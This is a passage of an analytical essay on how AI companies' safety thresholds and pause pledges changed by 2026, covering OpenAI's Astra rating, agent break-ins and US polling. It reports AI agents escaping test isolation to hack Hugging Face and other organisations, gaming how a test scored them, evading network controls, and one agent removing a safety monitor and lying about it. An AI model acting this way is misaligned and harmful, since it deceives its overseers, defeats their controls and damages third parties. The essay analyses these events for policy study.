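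There is little direct evidence for this objection. The Chatbot Arena votes measure satisfaction with answers, not support for limits. No published experiment seems to have compared people who see progress in small steps with people who see the same progress all at once. The pause letter is evidence against the objection, because it followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 within four months. If OpenAI had kept both models secret, the public would have had nothing to react to. But those two releases were unusually large steps, so they are weak evidence of how people respond to a long series of small ones.

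Companies can get used to releasing models too. Mowshowitz warns that a habit of releasing every model as soon as it is ready affects the whole industry's decisions. He supports iterative deployment for now, but only if companies use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

OpenAI did hold back models twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within what users had authorized.

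OpenAI wrote that the first episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", which is fair, because limited use did reveal the failures before a wider release. But if a release without problems suggests that earlier caution was excessive, and one with problems suggests that iterative deployment works, then neither result can count against continuing. A release is a real test only if the company says beforehand which findings would make it stop.

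## OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a policy stating what would make them stop. The policies were built on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance and promises to act on. No model was near the highest levels at the time, so the promises required little of the companies. In 2026 they became hard to keep. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February. OpenAI announced on 1 September that its model Astra had reached the highest level, "Critical", in cybersecurity, and began releasing it two days later.

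This looks like the fourth link, in which a limit is loosened as AI approaches it. But OpenAI had never promised to avoid building or releasing Critical models altogether, and it slowed its work on Astra as soon as it suspected the model was at the threshold.

### Two scores for every model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four risk levels, from low to critical, for cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model rated medium in cybersecurity might make skilled attackers more than twice as fast at key tasks. A critical model could find unknown flaws "across all software projects" and build working attacks on them without human help. A model would also count as critical if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal.

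OpenAI planned to run the same tests on each model twice, once without safety measures and once with them. It could release a model only if the second result, the post-mitigation score, was "medium" or below, and could develop a model further only if that score was "high" or below.

The 2023 text therefore allowed some models with critical abilities. If a model scored critical without safety measures, OpenAI could continue developing it once the measures lowered its score to high, and could also sell it once they lowered the score to medium. OpenAI had to stop work only on a model that still scored critical with the measures in place, and even then OpenAI (2023) allowed development that made the model safer. The company also listed "restricting deployment to trusted parties" as a possible mitigation, so a model too dangerous for the public might still qualify for release to a few customers.

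OpenAI called the framework a "living document" and its thresholds "speculative". Zvi Mowshowitz was glad the framework existed, but wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the critical thresholds "seem too high". In a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) repeated both limits and said they applied "currently", and it replaced them two months later.

### What changed in 2025

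OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no post-mitigation score. Before release, a model that reaches the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

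OpenAI said it was abandoning a "flawed approach", and its criticism was fair. A protected model that refuses every test question gets a low score, but an attacker who gets around the refusals still has its full abilities. In 2023, OpenAI tried to deal with this by calling for tests of the "worst known case". Under the 2025 version, it instead examines each way that harm could occur and how well each safeguard prevents it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch found this version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but complained that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't said how sure it needed to be that the safeguards worked.

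An outsider could at least have compared a post-mitigation score with a written definition of "medium", but would find it much harder to disprove OpenAI's claim that it has sufficiently minimized a risk. Under both versions, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

The thresholds themselves moved in both directions:

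| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | Critical if possible "across all software projects" | Critical if possible in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stricter |
| Helping anyone at all to make a known biological weapon | Critical | No longer part of the Critical definition | Looser |
| Automating AI research | Critical if fully autonomous | Critical if superhuman, or if progress is five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Probably looser |
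| Surviving and copying itself outside OpenAI's control | Critical | A subject for research, with no threshold | Looser |
| Persuasion | Four risk levels | Outside the framework | Looser |
| Safeguards against a model that acts against instructions | One sentence on alignment | Required before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity | Stricter |

Several of OpenAI's thresholds moved upwards, as most should have if the company had simply got used to more capable models. But the first cybersecurity test became easier to meet, and this made a difference for Astra. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI could have argued that a model which broke into a hardened browser and operating system still fell short of "all software projects". Whether the model reached the Critical level would then have depended on the other test, for new kinds of attack, which OpenAI left unchanged.

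OpenAI also removed the low and medium levels, saying it had never used them in practice. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review of the new version, concedes that every decent model would reach at least medium, but considers the lower levels useful for thinking about how dangerous a model is. Without them, a model can become considerably more dangerous before it gets any rating. As with the ARC-AGI resets, the change removed the part of the scale that models had already passed.

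### Fixed years and moving rivals

The 2025 text has an unusually direct protection against a shifting baseline. To decide whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and it measures the speed of AI research against 2024. In the simple model, these fixed years hold the baseline B constant. A model in 2030 that adds little to the chatbots of 2029 could still be far beyond the tools of 2021, and would then count as High.

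The clause on "marginal risk," however, lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

These conditions prevent companies from using the clause to undercut each other repeatedly. If two companies both followed it, the stricter one could relax its standards until they were just above the other's, but the laxer one could not use the clause to go lower. The least careful developer would still determine how far everyone else could relax. The word "meaningfully" also leaves room for small increases in risk to add up. If a company dismissed each 2% rise in overall risk as too small to matter, ten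 such adjustments would raise the risk by about 22%.

OpenAI's announcements about Astra contain no acknowledgement that it used this clause, so by its own rules it did not.

### Astra reaches the threshold

OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later it suspected that Astra might be Critical:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules |
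| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with restricted access to its advanced cyber functions |
| 5 November | Released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to vetted customers |

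In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. This training can be risky when the tasks involve running code or using the internet.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company acted on a preliminary conclusion it had reached the night before it published the post, after a few days of test results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

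OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence for the final rating. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws, which it used in an attack. In expert-led trials, it escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

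The safeguards had improved too. When tested with attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also ran tests that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

A refusal rate of 91.5% isn't enough to determine whether OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried five times would succeed at least once about 36% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and other software monitors for misuse and can intervene, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher for a skilled attacker who learns from each failure.

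OpenAI also limited the most dangerous functions to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that such restrictions also block some legitimate work on fixing flaws. The restrictions resemble the mitigation OpenAI had suggested in 2023, so the old text might have permitted this release as well. That would depend on whether the protected public version counted as medium, and OpenAI no longer calculates that score.

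### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause development when a model reached Critical. OpenAI actually promised to halt until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The framework's appendix sets out security controls only for High models. OpenAI described its safeguards for a Critical model in the same post that rated Astra and cleared it for release, so the halt never applied while Astra was officially Critical.

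Development had slowed before that but never stopped completely. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August where it met the new security rules. The large run that restarted on 28 August, four days before the official rating, was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI can say that it prepared the safeguards early, as the framework asks when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. A critic can reply that a company that suspects a model is Critical should stop all work on it until the standard is written.

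The threshold clearly had some effect, but not all of the pauses are evidence of that. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI says it paused training for two weeks mainly to secure its research systems after that incident. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe.

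The pause of 7 August is better evidence, because OpenAI linked it directly to the possible Critical rating and said that Astra had played no part in the break-in. The rating also led to stricter monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, after previously monitoring only some of its training and internal use. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. A company that regarded the threshold as a formality would have had little reason to add this monitoring or to announce that its own product might be dangerous.

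In September, OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models, after an agent got around its network controls. The stop lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI was still willing to stop, but it was responding to an incident, so we can learn little from this about the Critical threshold.

### The rewrite

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it hadn't done so when Astra reached that level. *Path to Astra* still links to the 2025 version. On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the rewrite was under way.

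No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by the start of December. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a compliance document that explains how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. The document leaves the framework in place. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document why a large reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it, and that the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". By mid-November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described such documents as part of the company's process and said that leading models now train without live internet access.

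So far, OpenAI has tightened its practices without changing its written rules. The new rules could still be looser. OpenAI will write them after learning what Astra can do and building a business on it, which makes it easier to fit the rules to the model. It will also know far more about what a Critical model needs than it did in 2023.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested an industry-wide ceiling based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower values are better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures on a logarithmic scale: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. Developers would commit not to go below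 an agreed value until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI.

A number like this doesn't change when people become harder to impress. But reasoning before answering raises a model's ability without lowering its perplexity. Developers also use different test data. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so nobody outside the company can check them.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed a more flexible limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the limit could change as confidence in safety methods grows and as human capabilities advance. If "human capabilities" includes what people can do with AI tools, better AI would raise the limit, and the baseline would shift by design.

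### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if a model's abilities exceeded the company's means of controlling them. Like OpenAI's limits, the policy allowed any level of ability once sufficient safeguards were in place.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued, in a passage Axios quotes in part, that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe if others carried on without strong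 protections.

That argument depends on whether the danger comes only from the first company to build a new kind of model. Suppose a careful company has a 5% chance of causing a disaster with such a model and a careless one has a 10% chance. If only the first company to build it poses a risk, and the careful company would have been first, its pause doubles the risk. But if each company's model poses a separate risk, the pause lowers the chance of at least one disaster from 14.5% to 10%.

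The new condition also removes the pledge in the cases where it would have mattered most. Suppose that safeguards for a new model take three months to build. A company with a six-month lead can wait and still be first, so it has little need of a pledge. A company with a one-month lead would fall two months behind if it waited, and a binding promise is meant to make it wait anyway. A "significant lead" is probably rare. Records on Epoch AI's index typically last about seven weeks, though a company's private lead may be longer.

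Companies evidently still pause, but they now have more freedom to decide when. Less than six months after Transformer reported the change under the title *The end of voluntary pauses*, OpenAI slowed Astra without any agreement that its rivals would wait. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic itself later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident.

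### Four explanations

Normalization could explain these changes, since people who work with each new model may stop seeing its abilities as alarming. Competition, better safeguards and a better understanding of the risk could also explain them, and several causes may have acted together.

Competition is by far the best-supported explanation for Anthropic's change. The company gave it as the reason, and the exception depends on a rival's position. Better safeguards would not explain the change, because a company whose safeguards were ready would not have needed to weaken a promise to wait for them. Normalization also fits badly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. Someone who had stopped worrying would be unlikely to ask for this, but it makes sense for someone who feared being the only one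 to stop. Still, Anthropic may have cited competition because it was a convenient reason, and Amodei made his public call seven months after the change, so it may not reflect the company's thinking at the time.

OpenAI's 2025 rewrite has more mixed causes. A better understanding of the risk led OpenAI to change how it judges safeguards, pay more attention to models that act against instructions, and make one threshold stricter. It included the clause on rivals because of competition. Normalization may have contributed to the removal of the lower levels and of persuasion, but OpenAI gave other reasons, and a company revising a long document for good reasons would also delete some things.

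The timing is suspicious, but it is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive. OpenAI replaced the old limits in April 2025, and in June it announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology. A company that wanted to avoid a limit would change it shortly before it applied, but so would one that took the limit seriously, read it closely for the first time in months and found that it didn't work.

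OpenAI's decision to release Astra rests mainly on its claim of better safeguards. The test results support this claim, although OpenAI ran the tests itself. In October it disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA. One case doesn't show that the safeguards failed overall, but it makes the perfect result in the trap tests less reassuring. Competition probably added pressure. California has sued OpenAI over an alleged culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation has not yet been tested in court.

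The release of GPT-6 Cyber is the closest thing to a sign of normalization after Astra. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work over a possible Critical rating. By November it was launching a Critical model built to find and exploit software flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that OpenAI planned to expand access within weeks. Yet the customers were vetted security specialists, and OpenAI had spent the autumn building protections. People should react less to a danger they have learned to handle, so a calmer launch does not by itself show that they had merely got used to it.

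Several tests could separate the explanations. To look for normalization, a researcher could show the companies' safety staff the same written description of an ability every year, without saying which models have it, and ask how dangerous it would be. If the ratings fell although neither safeguards nor knowledge of the risk had improved, normalization would be the likely cause. This would apply the frozen-model method from Chatbot Arena to judgments of danger, and nobody seems to have tried it. To find out whether the 2025 rewrite loosened the rules for Astra, outside testers could give the model, with its safeguards in place, a post-mitigation score under the 2023 rules. A score of medium would mean that OpenAI could have released it under either version. A test for competition is whether Anthropic restores its pledge if its rivals accept the same one.

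Outsiders now have some of the necessary access. ITPro reports that OpenAI has let four outside organizations study its models and safeguards and talk to its researchers. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four is assigned to find out why the company changed its thresholds. California's lawsuit might reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages.

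## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and public opinion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. AI companies disclosed more incidents over the next two months, some of their leaders called for slower progress, and large majorities of Americans told pollsters they were worried. This counts against the idea that people get used to AI gradually and stop being alarmed by it. But much of the worry is older than the break-ins, and some of it has little to do with what AI can do.

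### The same question since 2021

To find out whether people are getting used to AI, a pollster has to ask the same question again and again. Pew Research Center has asked American adults since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the results:

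| Year | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The latest wave, of 3,488 adults, ended on 28 June 2026, about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The 2021 question was slightly different in that it began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). The difference in wording probably matters little, because almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 waves, while ChatGPT was spreading and OpenAI released GPT-4.

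Concern rose by 14 points between those two waves and has stayed at the new level since 2023, while the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 36 points. If familiarity made people stop worrying, concern should have fallen by now. If worry depended on the total level of AI, more people should have become concerned as the models improved. The simple model predicts constant concern during steady progress for people whose baseline follows the present.

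Pew's question can't separate these explanations. It asks about the *increased* use of AI, so people may answer with recent changes in mind rather than total use. It also measures how many people lean towards concern, not how worried they are, so someone who was uneasy in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would be counted the same way both times.

Gallup's surveys with Bentley University provide better evidence that people were getting used to AI, at least for a while. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while the technology improved greatly. By May 2026, before any of the break-ins became public, the figure was back up to 39%.

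Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share who expected more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 53% for September. Of the three series, this is the only one with readings before and after the July break-in, and the share did not rise between them. The March poll had 1,397 respondents, so a two-point change is well within sampling error. The break-ins did not produce a general surge of pessimism, but they may have alarmed people in a way this question misses, since a hacked company isn't part of most people's day-to-day lives.

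Young adults are at least as worried about AI as older adults, whereas generational amnesia would predict less worry among people who have known chatbots for a larger part of their lives. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 55% of people under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first majority in that group. Among people over 30, most of the rise in concern had come by 2023. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

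*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) notes that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed than in the United States. A single comparison can't show whether people in those countries are becoming more or less worried.

People can also worry about AI and still underestimate how far it has come. Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. This is close to a fixed standard, since people's own driving and medical advice change slowly. The share who thought AI was worse fell by seven points for driving and five for medical advice, and Americans still rated AI below people on every task Gallup had asked about in both years. These are small changes for three years of rapid progress. (Some of the skepticism may be right, of course, since AI has not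 improved equally at everything.)

Quinnipiac's figures contain a similar hint. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Yet 21% said both times that AI affected their day-to-day life "a lot", and the share who said "not at all" rose from 14% to 17%. People may have taken AI into their routines and stopped noticing it, or AI may have mostly replaced a search engine for them and changed little else. In either case, the first link of the chain could hold without the third.

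### Jobs, data centers and human survival

In October 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked Americans about the risks of AI one by one for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. The poll had 2,545 respondents, though some questions went to only half of them. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the shares who saw a "high risk":

| Possible consequence of AI's growth | High risk |
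|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking ranked first in a poll taken three months after the Hugging Face break-in. No earlier poll used the same wording, so nobody can tell how much the answer changed or whether the break-in was the cause.

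Worry about jobs is better documented, and it has grown. Pew Research Center found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. When Quinnipiac asked the question without a time limit, the figure rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year. People are less worried about their own jobs. The share of employed people who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026.

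The same person often has more than one of these fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which he could picture running up and down the highway day and night. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that he also brought up the film *Terminator*. A fear of losing work to AI is partly a judgement about what AI can do, but it supports different laws, because someone who wants protection for truck drivers may not care whether a company builds superintelligence.

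Data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI, are less directly related to AI's abilities. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May that seven in ten Americans opposed having one built locally, including 48% who strongly opposed it. In September, Marketplace's *Can data centers ever be "good neighbors"?* (2026) cited a Pew survey in which 60% were not comfortable with one in their neighborhood, and discomfort had grown in every demographic group since the start of the year.

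People's objections to AI data centers are mostly local. In a *New York Times* and Siena University poll of 1,503 likely voters, 61% opposed building data centers for AI. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that 32% gave water use or the environment as their biggest worry, and 21% named the effect on local communities and resources. Another 18% cited a general distrust or dislike of AI, and 10% cited its regulation. In a separate poll, about 60% of voters supported limits on new data centers and worried about water supplies and electricity prices, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

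A ballot measure against a data center is therefore weak evidence that voters fear AI itself, unless the people who campaigned for it gave that as their reason. Someone who uses ChatGPT could still vote against a data center because of electricity bills. Opposition to data centers might still slow AI down by making computing power scarcer, but it could also disappear if companies paid for their own electricity and moved their data centers to the desert.

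The share of Americans who worry that AI threatens human survival depends heavily on which answers pollsters count. Quinnipiac University found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten it, and Common Dreams' headline figure, from a poll for Politico, is 63%. In the Ipsos poll, only 33% saw a high risk. The results are much closer when only the strongest answers are counted. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were "very concerned", and in Politico's, 37% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of it. So roughly a third of Americans seem seriously worried about extinction, and another quarter to a third will agree that they have some concern when asked.

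Even after the July break-in, in which AI acted on its own, more Americans worried about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents.

### Slower, paused or stopped

Whether a majority wants to halt AI depends on what else a pollster offers. Three polls from the autumn of 2026 gave different choices:

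| Poll | People asked | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults online | Pause development or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Adults nationwide | Four options, including stop and slow down | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| CNBC, 14–18 October | 1,000 registered voters | Pause until Congress adopts safety rules, or continue so as not to fall behind China | 52% pause, 32% continue |

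The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* report the first and last of these. About half of Americans choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue, but fewer than a third want to stop when slower development is also an option. The title of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, an article on a September poll, describes the result as a wish "to slow development but not stop it".

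A pause "until" something happens is also easier to accept than a ban, because each respondent can imagine a different end to it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. In the poll, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That total combines people who want proof first with people who would oppose development even with proof, and only the second group clearly wants a permanent limit.

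Many more people support rules that stop short of a halt. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a late-September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% held that view and only 8% thought development was too slow. About eight in ten called it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties.

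These majorities may matter less in an election than they seem, because a lawmaker can ignore a preference that 86% of voters hold if almost none of them would change their vote over it. Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But that question covered AI alone. In the Siena poll, most voters considered economic and foreign policy higher priorities than data centers, according to TechRadar.

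### From July to the White House accord

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the outside world. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

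On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, and Meta and Google made their own disclosures. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) lists private companies, research institutions and several government agencies among those affected over these months. OpenAI announced a pause in training in August. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

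By September, people in the AI industry were publicly warning about its dangers. Former and current Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, and AI company employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him.

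President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. In the Ipsos poll two weeks later, two-thirds of Americans still said that the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Members of both parties had proposed laws, but Pointer judged that none was likely to advance soon, because Congress was in recess before the November elections.

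If people pay less attention to AI as they get used to it, the later disclosures should have drawn less attention than the first. There is no good count of news coverage to test this, but the order of events makes a steady decline unlikely. Politico, CBS News, the Associated Press and Quinnipiac all published polls on AI in September or early October, two months after the attack and after several further disclosures. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Pollsters also had the elections in mind, so their interest isn't a reliable measure of the public's.

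A proper count of news coverage would have to account for the severity of each break-in and for the Hugging Face story coming out in at least three parts, from the victim's disclosure in July to the detailed reports in late August. Newspapers may usually give smaller break-ins less space, so a drop in coverage would suggest that such events had become ordinary only if the later break-ins were as serious as the earlier ones.

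### The fire alarm that people can argue about

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event would ever make people agree that it was time to act on AI. The essay starts with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. When three real participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in 38% of groups. If each of the three had decided independently and been as likely to report it as a student alone, the figure would have been 98%.

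Yudkowsky used this to explain what a fire alarm does. Smoke under the door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so people can leave without looking foolish. He thought that the signs of approaching AGI would always be open to dispute, like the smoke, and that many experts would keep saying it was far away until very late. People who waited for an indisputable signal would therefore wait until it was too late to act.

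Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubted that real fire alarms have the power Yudkowsky attributed to them, since people often ignore them or look around to see what others are doing. She also pointed out that people respond to many dangers without an alarm, as evidence builds up, respected people speak out, and taking precautions becomes less embarrassing. In her view, people may still act without one decisive signal, and it makes more sense to work on what stops them from acting than to wait for an alarm.

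The events of 2026 fit Yudkowsky's description of smoke quite well. METR's finding that the agents were trying to learn how a test scored them can reassure people who feared malice, but it can also worry those who think an AI could do great harm in pursuit of a trivial goal. The president and the heads of the leading companies drew opposite conclusions from the same incidents. The incidents did not lead everyone to agree that something had to be done.

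Yet people did act, as Grace would have expected. Companies delayed models, and rival executives said in public that progress should slow down. When the people who build AI ask for a slower pace, others who ask for it are harder to dismiss as cranks. This is part of what Yudkowsky said an alarm would do, though here it came from people rather than an event. Polls may help in the same way, because someone who is privately worried about AI has less reason to fear looking foolish after learning that 73% of the country shares the concern.

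Yudkowsky's argument, however, was about how close AGI is, and the break-ins don't show that. An agent can attack a company even if it is far worse than humans at most work. His claim is also hard to refute, because almost any reaction can seem too small to count as a response to a real alarm. To test it fairly, he or his critics would have to say beforehand how many governments or companies must act, and how fast.

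### How slow progress can produce sudden alarm

Political scientists have studied a similar pattern in other policy areas for decades. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that most policies hardly change for years and then change a great deal at once. During the quiet years, a small circle of specialists, companies and officials handles the subject, and everyone else accepts their favorable picture of it. This ends when that picture becomes negative and critics find another place to be heard, such as a different committee, a court or a state government. American nuclear power followed this pattern. People associated it with cheap energy and progress in the 1950s, but by the 1970s many associated it with accidents and waste.

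Gradual progress can cause a sudden change in the law. Suppose AI capability rises by 10 points a year while the law stays the same, and busy lawmakers act only when the gap reaches 50. They do nothing for four years and rewrite the law in the fifth, even though AI improved at the same rate every year. But if their baseline adapts as in the simple model, the gap they perceive never gets near 50, and they never act.

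An incident can change what people compare AI with. In that model, the level of AI is 40 in period 4 and 100 in period 10. People who have followed every release feel a gap of about 20 in period 10. People who last paid attention in period 4 still picture AI at 40, so if a break-in suddenly shows them what it can do, they feel a gap of 60. The least attentive people get the biggest shock because their baseline has not moved. Gradual progress and sudden alarm can therefore coexist, even if everyone adapts to what they see.

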